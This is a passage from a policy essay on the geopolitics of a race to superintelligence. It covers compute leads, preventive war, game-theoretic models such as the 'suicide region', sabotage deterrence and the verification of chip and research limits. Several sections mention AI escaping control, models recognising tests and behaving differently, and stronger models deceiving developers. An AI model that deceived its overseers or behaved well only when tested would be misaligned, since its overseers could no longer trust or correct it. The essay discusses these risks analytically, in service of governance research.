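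The effect grows with time. Suppose that each year the group doubles its compute, while a country it has cut off increases its own by 50 per cent. An advantage of nine to one, roughly what Parrack estimates for the United States over China, would become 21 to one after three years. If research speed rises with the square root of compute, the group's research would go from being three times as fast as the outsider's to 4.6 times as fast.

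The outsider never agrees to this, and consent within the group may weaken too. The Netherlands or South Korea can refuse to supply the next generation of chips, but has little control over chips already running in American data centres. If superintelligence were developed there first, the partners would have helped to create a power that no longer needed them. They might ask for guarantees in advance, such as a share of the compute, or data centres on their own territory.

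The group's weak point is the factories in Taiwan, which a state that expected to lose permanently could blockade or destroy. Everyone would lose most of their supply of new chips, but the group would keep its much larger existing stock, so the attack might preserve its lead instead of ending it. An outsider would therefore need to use this threat early.

### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke, of the research organisation Convergence Analysis, and Futerman, of the University of Oxford, accept for the sake of argument that superintelligence would be decisive, and assume that states know this and mainly want to survive. Aschenbrenner and others conclude from these assumptions that the United States must race. Katzke and Futerman argue that the same assumptions make a race self-defeating, because the winner would have to get past three dangers.

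The first is its rivals, China and Russia, which would see a project that could break their nuclear deterrent as a threat to their existence. They might tolerate it if they did not know how important it was, but then they would not be racing, and the United States would have no reason to race either. They might tolerate it if they did not know how far it had progressed, but a project of this size would be very hard to hide. They might also tolerate it if they expected to win themselves, but that would require a close race, in which the United States would have no spare time for safety.

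Good security stops rivals from keeping up with the project through spying, but it gives them more reason to attack it. The tightest security would also put the work in a few isolated places, where a single strike could do more damage.

The next danger is loss of control. Katzke and Futerman argue that anyone who expects a decisive advantage should worry about it more, though they take no position on how likely it is in general. An AI that could defeat the armed forces of every great power could also defeat those of its owner. It would also have to be far ahead of all other AI when it appeared, which suggests that its abilities had grown extremely fast. Methods that controlled the previous system might fail on one so much stronger, and researchers would have little time to invent new ones.

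If the leading country avoids war and keeps control of the system, a few people would command it, whether the heads of a company, the leader of the project or part of the security services. The system would give them an advantage over their own country's courts, legislature and army as well as over foreign armies, which would make a coup far easier. If the project were built quickly and in secret, the public would have little chance to set limits beforehand. Katzke and Futerman conclude that an American victory might destroy the liberal democracy that the race was meant to defend.

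They model the choice as a trust dilemma. If both states hold back, each gets 10 points. If both race, each gets one. If only one races, it gets two and the other gets nothing. (The table in their paper swaps the last two payoffs, but their explanation makes the intended order clear.) Each state does best by doing what the other does. In a prisoner's dilemma, each state would do better to race whatever the other did.

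With these numbers, a state should hold back if it sees more than an 11 per cent chance that its rival will do the same. The result depends heavily on how bad winning is assumed to be. If a state that races alone gets nine points instead of two, it should hold back only if it is more than 50 per cent confident that its rival will too, and if it gets more than 10, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. So the model shows how states should behave if they already believe racing is dangerous, and why inspection could then be enough to keep an agreement together, but it doesn't show that racing is dangerous.

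### What supporters of a lead reply

Supporters can accept most of these dangers and still prefer to race, because holding back is dangerous too. Katzke and Futerman themselves give an example in which the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers just as bad as losing control. A government that cares only about its own survival will go ahead. To change its mind, an agreement would have to reduce the chance of China building superintelligence to below 10 per cent, and supporters doubt that any inspection system could do so.

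Aschenbrenner's argument for spending part of a long lead on safety is a good reply to the claim that every race is reckless, but a comfortable lead also gives rivals the most reason to attack. Offering them a share of the benefits might calm them. Amodei's 2024 essay combined that offer with hopes for "robust military superiority" and an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed, and those hopes are unlikely to reassure Russian and Chinese leaders.

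Aschenbrenner trusts American checks and balances, which have survived other powerful technologies, to constrain power at home. The US army could overthrow the government but does not, partly because many of its members would refuse to take part. Katzke and Futerman note that a superintelligence would need a similar ability to refuse illegal orders. Supporters could make this a requirement of the project and also require several branches of government to approve important uses. However, engineers do not yet know how to guarantee that a superintelligence would refuse illegal orders, and a project in a hurry might postpone the work.

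Some people reject the choice between a race and a treaty. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes a range of American strategies in the newsletter Import AI. Supporters of one, acceleration, assume that restricting AI is more dangerous than developing it, and they rely on markets and competition. They need not believe that one project could gain a decisive lead. If AI spreads quickly, no project will stay far enough ahead to dominate the others, though more people will be able to misuse it. Katzke and Futerman themselves see no contradiction in the United States pursuing general technological leadership without racing to superintelligence.

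### How alignment and time change the best strategy

Much of this disagreement comes from different beliefs about how hard alignment is, and so about how much longer a safe route to superintelligence would take than the fastest one. If the safe route takes three months longer, a country with an eight-month lead can take it and still be first. If it takes three years longer, no lead is long enough by current estimates, and only an agreement with the main rivals can provide the time. If it takes several decades longer, or nobody knows how much longer, only a long halt would help. Whoever won the race would lose control too, so it would hardly matter who did.

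The time left before superintelligence also matters. If alignment is fairly easy and superintelligence is 20 years away, governments can develop standards and inspections step by step and have little reason to accept the risks of a race. If alignment is fairly easy but superintelligence is two years away, they may not manage to negotiate anything, and the case for a lead is strongest. The worst situation is when alignment is hard and time is short, because governments then have little time to negotiate the agreement they badly need. They would probably have to begin with crude measures, such as switching off the largest clusters, and work out the details later.

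Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, assess the options from a pessimistic standpoint. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which also produced the draft treaty to halt development. They compare a global halt with a US national project that seeks control over AI worldwide, and rate the risks of losing control and of war as low for the halt and high for the national project. The project does well only on keeping AI from terrorists, a risk they rate as low for both. They also list what the project would have to achieve, including staying ahead, avoiding war, aligning its AI, turning better AI into a decisive advantage, and preventing a seizure of power at home. Someone who thinks alignment is likely to succeed would change the rating for loss of control but not necessarily the others.

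Governments have to choose before they know how hard alignment is, and the evidence may mislead them. Rendall and colleagues point out that the most advanced models can often tell when they are being tested and sometimes change their behaviour in response. A model might therefore behave well in tests because it is aligned or only because it has recognised the test. If a government wrongly concludes that a model is aligned, it will think its lead is long enough to solve alignment when it is not.

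This uncertainty favours choices that a government can reverse. Barnett and Scher recommend building an "off switch" now, meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to halt AI development whenever governments decide to. Even people who are not worried about alignment might want one, since the same tools would help against terrorism and dangerous rivalry. A country that prepared for a halt could still race later, though with some delay. The reverse is harder, because a state that has openly tried to dominate its rivals will struggle to persuade them that it has stopped.

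### Observations that would settle each step

| Step | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| AI makes AI research much faster | AI makes new discoveries in AI research without help, and progress speeds up more than extra compute can explain | AI does nearly all the work, but progress continues at the old pace |
| The leader pulls away | The gap to the next country grows after the leader automates its research | Followers still match new models within months |
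| Better AI becomes power | New weapons or factories are ready in a fraction of the usual time, or AI takes over well-defended networks in exercises | Testing, production and training of staff take as long as before |
| Rivals cannot respond | A navy can follow all its own submarines for months, and interceptors can pick out realistic decoys | Cheap countermeasures hide the submarines again or defeat the interceptors |
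| The leader controls its AI | Researchers can correctly predict how a model behaves when it does not know about a test, and several institutions can each stop its use | Stronger models deceive their developers more often, or a few officials can use them without approval |

Outsiders can follow the first two steps fairly well. Epoch AI plans to repeat and expand its experiment, and Britain's AI Security Institute tests open-source models to see how abilities spread, as described in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. But companies have stronger models than the ones they release, so a public comparison could miss when a gap begins to grow. A government could learn about submarines and interceptors from exercises with its own forces, but it would have strong reasons to keep the results secret.

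## Do races and threats of force lead to war?

War destroys things that both sides value, so two governments that could foresee its outcome should both prefer a settlement. James Fearon asked in a 1995 article, *Rationalist Explanations for War*, why they sometimes fight anyway. Part of his answer is the commitment problem. A state that is growing stronger may sincerely promise to respect its rival's interests, but nothing will hold it to that promise once it is strong enough to break it. The rival knows this and may start a preventive war because it expects to be weaker later.

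Suppose two states dispute something worth 100 points, each is equally likely to win a war over it, and each would lose 10 points by fighting, whoever wins. Each can expect 40 points from war, so both would prefer an equal split, which gives them 50 each. Now suppose one state will soon be certain to win any war, and so able to take everything. The other can expect 40 points if it fights now and nothing if it waits. Both would do better with a lasting equal split than with war, but no court can make the rising state keep to it.

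### When a preventive attack pays

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, apply this problem to AI. In their model one state is about to gain a decisive lead, and its rival must decide whether to attack first. If the rival is certain that the leader will use the lead to destroy its independence, it attacks when that loss, *V*, is greater than the cost of war, *c*. Real governments are less certain. Let *p* be the chance that the leader gains a decisive lead and uses it in this way, and *s* the chance that an attack prevents this. The attack then pays if

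*s × p × V > c*

With *V* at 100 and *c* at 30, an attack that is sure to work is worthwhile if *p* is above 30 per cent. If the attack has only a 50 per cent chance of working, *p* must be above 60 per cent. A nuclear war might be almost as bad as losing independence, and with *c* at 90, even an attack sure to work is worthwhile only if *p* is above 90 per cent. Secret sabotage with *c* at 2 and a 50 per cent chance of working is worthwhile if *p* is above 4 per cent. A frightened government therefore has reason to try sabotage long before it has reason to start a war, and the greater danger may be that sabotage escalates further than the government expected.

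Governments act on what they believe these numbers to be, as Karl Mueller points out in an essay in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania. A government might attack because it feared that AI could disarm a nuclear power, even if AI never could. To prevent such an attack, Mueller writes, a state can protect its AI projects (which lowers *s*), threaten to retaliate (which raises *c*), or reassure its rivals (which lowers *p*). Threats of retaliation work poorly against sabotage or assassination, because the victim may not know who was responsible.

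A state that fears a rival's lead in AI can also make itself less vulnerable. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that the United States should become more resilient and better able to counter an enemy's AI-enabled forces, however fast AI develops. A country that expected to survive a rival's lead would have less to lose from it, and so less reason to attack.

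### How likely is a preventive war over AI?

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper, examine three scenarios and judge the probability of war to be low in absolute terms. They think a leading state is more likely to start a preventive war to keep a monopoly on AGI than a trailing state is to start one to stop a rival from getting a monopoly. This is plausible because a state that already has AGI knows what AGI can do and would fight with the advantage, whereas a state without it would have to risk war against a stronger opponent on the basis of a forecast. Some Americans urged an attack on the Soviet Union for a similar reason after 1945. The finding gives some reason to doubt that war becomes unlikely once the United States is safely ahead.

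The risk also depends on whether leaders take AGI seriously. Clark (2025) discusses a later version of the study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, in *Import AI 430*. He warns that government advisers who convince leaders that AI will transform the balance of power may make war more likely, while those who keep quiet have to hope that the technology itself brings stability when it arrives. Rendall and colleagues point out that leaders who dismiss superintelligence as science fiction are less likely to attack over it, but also less likely to guard against losing control of it.

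Two other contributors to the RAND collection disagree about whether a faster race would be more dangerous. Sarah Kreps thinks the most dangerous time is a long period before AGI in which no government knows how far its rivals have got. She argues that a faster and more open race would shorten that period and give everyone similar expectations. Miles Brundage thinks speed is dangerous because companies and governments in a hurry neglect safety and security. Kreps's argument depends on the race being open as well as fast, but racing states have strong reasons for secrecy.

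### The "suicide region"

One might expect the danger of losing control of AI to restrain a race, as the danger of nuclear war restrained the superpowers. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, uses game theory to argue that it will not. The argument starts from a state considering a nuclear first strike, which pays only if the prize is worth more than

*V\* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π*

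Here π is the chance that the strike destroys the rival's weapons before it can retaliate, *D* is the loss from nuclear war, and *I* is what the attacker spends whatever happens. Let *D* be 100 and *I* be 5. To justify an attack, the prize must be worth more than 950 if the strike has a 10 per cent chance of success, but only about 17 if the chance is 90 per cent. A reliable second strike keeps π low, which makes attack unattractive even for a very large prize.

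In the AGI race, two states decide whether to deploy a system that may not be safe. Here π is the chance that the AI is aligned, *D* is the cost of a catastrophe to each state, and *I* is the cost of the project. The state that deploys first can expect π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*. The other gets none of the prize but suffers the same catastrophe if the AI is misaligned, so it can expect −(1 − π)*D*. The expected cost of a catastrophe is the same in both cases, so it doesn't affect the decision, and a state deploys whenever the prize *V* is worth more than *I*/π.

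| Chance of success (π) | Cost of disaster (*D*) | A nuclear first strike pays above | A state in the AGI race deploys above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 950 | 50 |
| 10% | 200 | 1,850 | 50 |
| 90% | 100 | 17 | 5.6 |
| 90% | 200 | 28 | 5.6 |

Doubling the cost of disaster roughly doubles the prize needed to justify a nuclear strike when π is 10 per cent, but does not change the prize needed for a state to deploy in the AGI race. Deploying leaves a state better off than if nobody had deployed only when the prize exceeds the nuclear-strike threshold. In the first row, a state will therefore deploy for any prize between 50 and 950 even though it expects this to leave it worse off. Tan calls this range the suicide region. A worse catastrophe widens it by raising the upper limit but not the lower one.

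The nuclear standoff is different because a state that waits survives and a state that attacks risks retaliation. In Tan's AGI race, the winner dominates the loser so completely that the loser cannot retaliate, and waiting does not protect a state from an AI that escapes control. This result depends on strong assumptions: the winner takes everything, both states suffer equally from a catastrophe, each is equally likely to cause one, and if one state waits, the other will deploy.

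This last assumption matters a great deal. Suppose instead that the rival deploys with probability *r* if the first state holds back. With π at 10 per cent and *D* at 100, the first state deploys for a prize above 50 if *r* is 100 per cent, above 140 if *r* is 90 per cent, and above 500 if *r* is 50 per cent. A state that sees a moderate chance of its rival holding back therefore needs a much larger prize before it deploys. This helps to explain why RAND's *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* reaches a more hopeful result. In that model, as Tan describes it, states can cooperate stably if the harm to them from misalignment would exceed their gain from being first. Tan replies that the RAND model covers the choice to start a race, whereas in a race already under way each side assumes the other will accelerate.

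The assumption that the winner takes everything is also doubtful if, as Fearon argues, nuclear weapons would still protect the loser from conquest. Sharing the benefits of AI would reduce the pressure further, but in the first row's case, Tan's formula implies that the loser would have to receive about 49 per cent of them before either state would wait as long as their joint interest requires. Tan also suggests making states post a large deposit that they forfeit if they deploy AI without a safety certificate. The ideal deposit is twice what the catastrophe would cost each state, and Tan accepts that nobody could pay this if the catastrophe were global ruin.

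A state that trusts its own engineers more than its rival's has even more reason to hurry. If it thinks its AI has a 30 per cent chance of being aligned and its rival's only 10 per cent, then deploying first is worth 20 points to it for safety alone. The project costs only five points, so the state would deploy even if the AI brought it no other benefit. This complicates the case for having a responsible country lead, because each side may believe that it is the responsible one.

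In Tan's model, states can only deploy or wait. A real state that was losing could also attack. If it believed that its rival would deploy regardless of the danger, it would have little reason to wait. The model suggests that a shared fear of catastrophe may not be enough to stop a race, but it does not show that a race leads to war.

### Would deterrence by sabotage hold?

Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, states would sabotage any rival's bid for dominance, which gives a frightened state an option short of war. Barnett and Scher still rate the risk of war under such a system as high, the same rating they give an American national project. They think the system can be stable only if each state can detect and stop a dangerous project before it becomes decisive.

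It is unclear whether rivals could see that a project was nearing superintelligence. A large training run uses many thousands of chips and is hard to hide, but a small amount of further training on an existing model might be enough for a dangerous advance. IAPS expects China to follow American projects closely because Chinese spies are capable and American security is too weak to keep them out. However, influential people in China are more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence, so Beijing might see a project clearly and still misjudge it. To make projects easier to see, Barnett and Scher suggest that governments agree not to put data centres in bunkers or on submarines, and that they record where chips are before anyone has a reason to hide them.

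This openness to rival states is hard to combine with protecting the models from theft by criminals and terrorists. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level security scale on which only the top level can withstand the most capable states. AI companies were generally thought to be at level two or three in 2025, so rival states could break in, but some criminals probably could too. A project might later use large numbers of AIs to find and repair its own weaknesses, which would keep out both states and criminals. The best solution is probably to admit inspectors and keep everyone else out, but then the system depends on consent to inspection.

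A red line has to match the danger, and both sides must know where it is and be able to see when someone crosses it. Barnett and Scher give the example of training a model with advanced cyberattack abilities. That line matches the danger well, but outsiders cannot easily observe when it is crossed. The size of a training run is easier to observe but a poorer guide to what the model can do. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a vague line can still deter. Governments could also make the exact line matter less by giving themselves more time to respond, for instance by dismantling some data centres or deleting AIs that can automate research, though it would be difficult to verify that nobody had kept a copy of those AIs.

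The threat must also be believable. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and they think a government might take a similar risk if a rival's AI were clearly undergoing an intelligence explosion. By then there would be very little time left. Threats of cyberattack are more believable, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe that even in wartime, states with strong cyber forces have seldom caused damage that was both severe and precisely targeted. They also worry that if a rival began to hide its projects, a government might fire missiles at a data centre it wrongly believed was training the most advanced AI.

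Sabotage may not work twice, because each attack shows the victim a weakness that it can repair. Barnett and Scher suggest that the attacker could eventually run out of methods. It might find new ones, especially with better AI, and even one successful attack could allow time for negotiations. They also ask whether countries could set up the means of sabotage together, in some acceptable version of "putting bombs under each other's data centers". Such an arrangement would make the threat last longer, but governments willing to agree to it could probably agree to limits on AI too.

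These problems are likely to get worse together. As projects become more secure, spying and cyberattacks stop working, which leaves only missiles. Deterrence by sabotage is therefore probably safest while AI is still fairly weak, and most likely to cause a war when one side is close to a decisive lead.

### The case against racing

Rendall and colleagues think that in a race the United States would risk being overtaken, provoking a war, and losing control of AI. Their only argument for the first risk is that at most one country can win, and it might not be the United States. This is a weak reason not to race, since a country that holds back can be overtaken too.

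Their argument about war is stronger, and much of it applies even if no one plans an attack. A race would speed up the automation of armed forces and leave leaders less time to decide in a crisis. A nuclear state that was falling behind might let machines decide when to launch, and the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent. Secret cyberattacks could make both sides overconfident, because the victim would not know that its weapons were compromised and the attacker would expect them to fail. A race would also raise the stakes over Taiwan, which China claims, because of the island's chip factories.

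They consider losing control of a superintelligence the worst danger. A race leaves less time and money for alignment research, and secrecy makes it harder to share the results. A 2020 survey they cite found 72 projects working on AGI in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns. If only careful developers slow down, careless ones may finish first.

Someone who is sure that China will race regardless can accept all this and still want to race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a country should do in that case, but they think no rival is certain to race. They illustrate the choice with rough payoffs. Each country gets three points if neither races and one if both do. If only one races, it gets three and the other gets nothing. A country therefore gains nothing by starting a race, but loses a point by staying out of one that has already begun. With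 these payoffs, a country should race only if it expects its rival to, so it matters a great deal whether each can convince the other that it will not race.

### How a leader could reassure its rivals

*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience as an alternative to threats of attack. Patell and Guest work out what restraint by the leading country might involve, asking how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, even if it could. Reassuring them would be in its own interest, because it would suffer badly in a preventive war even if it won.

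Promises about superintelligence are hard to believe because AI might change so much. A country's behaviour today is weak evidence of what it would do with far more power, and a sum of money that seems huge now might be trivial to an economy transformed by AI. Governments also change, so China might trust one American president and fear the next.

States often make promises believable by giving something up, but spending money in advance would not help here. Suppose an aggressive state could gain 100 points by dominating its rivals. It would be willing to give up 20 to look peaceful until it was ready, so its rivals could not treat the spending as evidence of peaceful intentions. A penalty for breaking the promise can work, but only if it is at least as large as the 100-point gain. Damage to reputation is unlikely to be that large. American voters might not punish a president for breaking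 a promise to an adversary, and foreign governments could do little to a country that already dominated them.

The United States might face a larger penalty for attacking a rival if it kept many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and used them remotely. The host could seize or destroy the chips in response to an attack. Plan A includes a similar arrangement, with American data centres in Mongolia, but the United States could adopt this one without a treaty. It might try to recover the chips by force, but it would then have to act against the host and the rival at the same time.

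Patell and Guest also consider weapons that can fire only after an enemy attack, missiles that disable themselves over a rival's territory, and a switch that cuts power to American military data centres if it detects an American first strike. Such a switch would have to resist deception, because each side would have reason to try to fool it. Patell and Guest admit that these ideas are far outside current policy and that it is not obvious the United States should accept them.

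More modest steps could begin sooner. The United States could appoint officials with a record of restraint and instruct its AI systems to respect other countries' sovereignty. Congress could require the president to consult it before a first strike and could tighten the rules that let presidents delay reporting covert operations. Some of these measures might backfire, because special rules for AI weapons could suggest that such weapons are nearly ready. Rendall and colleagues also propose sharing solutions to the alignment problem, as the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The leading country would give up little by doing so, since no country wants its rivals to lose control of their AI.

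None of these steps would satisfy a rival that was sure the United States meant to dominate it, but most governments will be unsure. If a rival would attack only when it saw more than a 30 per cent chance of being dominated, measures that reduced its estimate from 40 to 25 per cent would prevent war. The measures might need to last only until the rival expected to catch up. Patell and Guest therefore think restraint is much more practical under realistic uncertainty than in the worst case.

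The strongest reassurance the United States could offer a rival would be AI that cannot or will not help to dominate another country. Developers cannot yet guarantee that an AI will refuse to do this, and any successor it helped to design would have to refuse too. The rival would also need to check that the AI systems it knew about had these limits, and that the United States had no others. To rule out a secret data centre, the rival would have to track a large share of the computing power in the United States.

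## Could a secret breach of an agreement be caught in time?

Any government that signs limits on AI will worry about breakout, which means resuming forbidden development, secretly or openly, to get ahead. Verification, the process by which the parties check each other's compliance, has to expose a breakout within the response window, the time a state has to act before its rival's breakout becomes decisive. If the window is one year, inspections that always find violations but take two years to do so are too slow.

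*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides the work of detecting a breach into three tasks. Inspectors must follow new chips from the factory to a monitored site, find existing chips that nobody has declared, and make sure monitored chips do only permitted work. If the agreement also restricts research, they must also watch researchers.

### Counting the chips

New chips are the easiest to track because few companies can make them. TSMC dominates the advanced packaging that joins AI processors to their memory, and only three companies make that memory. If inspectors at these sites lost track of the chips, governments could halt production. Koopmanschap and Barten think this would work today. Chips could still disappear in transit, and a state might one day build a secret factory, though none could make frontier chips now. Inspectors would also need access to the Chinese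 factories that supply much of China's own market.

Existing chips are harder to account for. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but has identified the buildings that house only 15 per cent. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that more work would still leave about a million chips, or 5 per cent of the total, unaccounted for. Plan A assumes each side hides only about 1.5 per cent. Governments can demand sales records that Epoch AI cannot see, but a government that is hiding chips will not hand over the records that expose them.

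Although a state can easily show that it has a data centre, it can hardly prove that it has no others. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, points out that a finite stock of chips helps, because the more of those chips inspectors have seen, the fewer a state can be hiding.

### Finding a hidden data centre

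Chips turn electricity into heat, so a large data centre needs cooling equipment that is visible in satellite images. The smaller the site, the more it looks like an ordinary building. Koopmanschap and Barten compare sites by the number of Nvidia H100s that would give the same computing power. The last column below uses the same chip speed as the earlier estimates for the draft treaty.

| Size of site | Power | What an observer would see | Time to perform 10²⁴ operations |
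|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual on so small a building | Just over a day |
| 1,000 H100s | 1 megawatt | Chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | 12 days |
| 100 H100s | 0.1 megawatts | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 4 months |

The satellite evidence comes from one open-source test, in which a computer program found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better, but nobody was trying to hide those data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten think a determined state might conceal 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though the upper end would be difficult.

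Electricity records could help reveal a secret data centre, but a steady load of 10 megawatts might also be a smelter or a cryptocurrency mine, and inspectors would need the local utility to cooperate. Some people have suggested that states might put data centres under the sea. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) notes that nobody had seriously studied whether others could detect them, and assesses detection by heat, sound and imagery.

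On these figures, a site too small for satellites to pick out could, in under two weeks, complete a training run above the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations. Even the 16 H100s that an owner may keep outside monitored sites could reach the stricter limit on further training of older models in about ten weeks. Other proposals would ban training only above 10²⁷ operations, which would take 10,000 H100s more than three years. A low limit keeps development further from dangerous AI but is much harder to enforce.

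### Checking what declared chips do

At a declared data centre, inspectors need to know whether the chips are running existing models for customers or training a new one. A crude method available now is to switch off any chips whose work inspectors cannot check and monitor that they stay off. Koopmanschap and Barten rely on complete shutdown as the last resort. A total halt is therefore easier to verify than an agreement that lets companies keep selling AI services, but it would deprive everyone of those services.

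To avoid a shutdown, inspectors would have to check computations without learning the secrets in them. Harack and colleagues describe a system that might work as follows:

1. While the chips run, trusted equipment turns the code, data and model into a short string of characters. The string reveals nothing about them, but it will not match if the operator later substitutes something else.
2. The operator sends the originals, encrypted, to a neutral data centre that the parties build and guard together.
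3. Computers there confirm that the originals match the string and test whether they comply with the rules, for instance by repeating part of a training run.
4. Each government learns the result of the test and nothing more.

Some leading chips already have security features that could produce the strings, but designing new features and getting them into enough chips would take several years. A suspicious government also couldn't examine the full structure of a finished chip without destroying it. Separate devices on a data centre's network may be quicker to introduce. They don't need the most advanced factories, so rivals could make them together, perhaps within months. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) develops a version that records traffic where the data centre connects to the outside world.

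Harack and colleagues conclude that states cannot yet verify rules on data-centre computations, but could after a few years of serious effort. Their assumptions are pessimistic, for example that developers can train large models across many small sites and that algorithms improve fast. The neutral data centre is probably the weakest part, since it would have to keep military and commercial secrets safe from the states that run it. The system also covers only chips that inspectors know about.

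### Watching research

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 measures that could help enforce the draft treaty's restrictions on research. Scher, who also co-wrote the draft, thinks whistleblowers and intelligence agencies would be best at finding secret projects. Governments could offer whistleblowers money, and asylum for their families. They could start doing this quickly, along with interviewing researchers and collecting signed statements from several employees that no banned work is under way.

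Automated checks at known AI companies would need more development. An AI could read a company's code and report only signs of banned research, but outside inspectors would have to know that it had seen all the code and that nobody had tricked it. Other software could check users' conversations with AI models for signs that someone is using the models for banned research. Companies already screen for other kinds of misuse, but proving to a foreign government that they were screening everything would be much harder.

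Small experiments would escape most of this monitoring. Scher cites a study of two leading models, which found that researchers had used less computing power than eight H100s provide to develop about half of the models' new methods. No known technique could find every cluster that small. However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers eventually need more chips. If they use a monitored data centre, inspectors could notice that the training code contains an unfamiliar method.

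The small number of people who can do this work, perhaps tens of thousands, also helps. Scher guesses that a legal ban would cut frontier research effort to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level. As AI takes over the work, the number of human experts will matter less. A secret project would then need chips and a copy of a capable model, and it would have fewer employees who might report it. Scher therefore regards secret data centres as the hardest problem for research restrictions too.

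### When inspection threatens security

A state with nothing to hide may still have good reason to keep inspectors out. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain this with a model in which one state might arm in secret and another might monitor it. Leaving out a discount for delay, the first state keeps a deal if

*[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k*

Here λ is the chance that secret arming succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the other side detects the arming if it has not yet succeeded. *S* is the value the deal creates by avoiding an arms race or war, *G* is the value of success to the cheater, and *k* is the cost of trying. Suppose λ is 10 per cent, *S* is 20, *G* is 100 and *k* is 2. The deal then holds only if the chance of detection, τ, is at least 33 per cent. If spying alone gives a 20 per cent chance, the deal also needs inspectors.

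Inspectors also learn things that would help their own side in a war. If they learn enough, their government may be better off breaking the agreement and using what they learned, and the inspected state will expect this. Sometimes no level of inspection is both thorough enough for one side and safe enough for the other. Coe and Vaynman argue that Iraq obstructed inspectors after the Gulf War for this reason, and that most Cold War agreements covered only weapons that each side could count from outside.

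A complete register of AI chips would also serve as a list of targets. Armed forces that depend on AI will not want a rival to know where all their chips are. Harack and colleagues suggest that governments keep AI data centres away from military bases, and that engineers explore mobile data centres that report what their chips are doing but not where they are. Mobile data centres would make inspection safer for the inspected state, but they would weaken any plan that relies on rivals being able to destroy each other's chips, such as Plan A or Mutual Assured AI Malfunction.

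Inspection does a state less harm if its rival already knows its secrets. If Chinese spies have penetrated American laboratories as thoroughly as some analysts believe, Chinese inspectors would learn little new. Officials may still find it hard to accept that argument in public. In a 2026 book, Vaynman argues that domestic political upheaval, such as a change of leader, can make arms control possible. Governments that had expected deception may then take a calculated risk on intensive inspection.

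### How long is the response window?

Gan models how much time inspectors would have to catch a secret breach. The numbers illustrate a scenario and do not estimate the real capabilities of the United States, China or anyone else. Gan simply chose some of the most important numbers, including the cost of monitoring and the value that governments place on winning.

As in Gan's example of a leader that halts alone, the follower starts six months behind and makes most of its progress by learning from the leader. This time both countries pause, and then the follower secretly resumes. If its own research runs at a constant speed, it catches up after

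*T = ln(1 + u) / δ*

months, where δ is the share of the gap that it closes by learning each month, and *u* is the ratio of learned progress to its own progress at the start. With δ at about 13 per cent and *u* at 3.9, this comes to 12 months. Gan's full model gives the same figure at the start of the pause. However, it also assumes that compute goes on doubling every six months during the pause, which doubles the speed of research every year. A follower that breaks out later therefore catches up sooner, although neither country has visibly moved.

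Each country gets 2.5 points if both keep the pause and one point if both race. A country that secretly breaks the pause gets 3.2 points if the other does not respond in time. If inspectors catch it in time, the other country restarts and both are back in the race. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of being caught in time reaches 32 per cent. As the time available to respond shrinks, inspectors have to work harder to keep the chance that high, and each government will give up at most 1.5 points for this, which is all it gains from the agreement.

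| Months into the pause | Time the follower needs to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring, per country |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 months | 0.86 points |
| 12 | 8.61 months | 1.20 points |
| 18 | 7.10 months | 1.46 points |
| 18.9 | 6.89 months | 1.50 points |
| 24 | 5.74 months | 1.80 points |

The critical response window is 6.89 months. After month 18.9, inspectors could still deter a breakout, but the burden of monitoring would outweigh the agreement's benefits for each government, so voluntary cooperation could no longer be sustained.

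This is a modest standard. A follower that cheated anyway would get away with it 68 per cent of the time. Catching nine out of ten breaches within the first year would take about 5.2 points from each country, more than three times what either would give up. A government that considers even one successful breakout intolerable could not accept such an agreement, even if it expected the threat of detection to deter cheating.

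### Which assumptions matter most?

| Change to the scenario | Last month in which cooperation is supportable |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never |

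Gan's model assumes a three-year pause and stops applying at month 31.8, when so little of the pause remains that the leader would restart before a cheater could catch up. Matched safety research helps by making the pause safer, and so more valuable to both sides. A follower with equal compute catches up in only 4.4 months, so an agreement cannot begin at the original cost of monitoring, though it could at half that cost.

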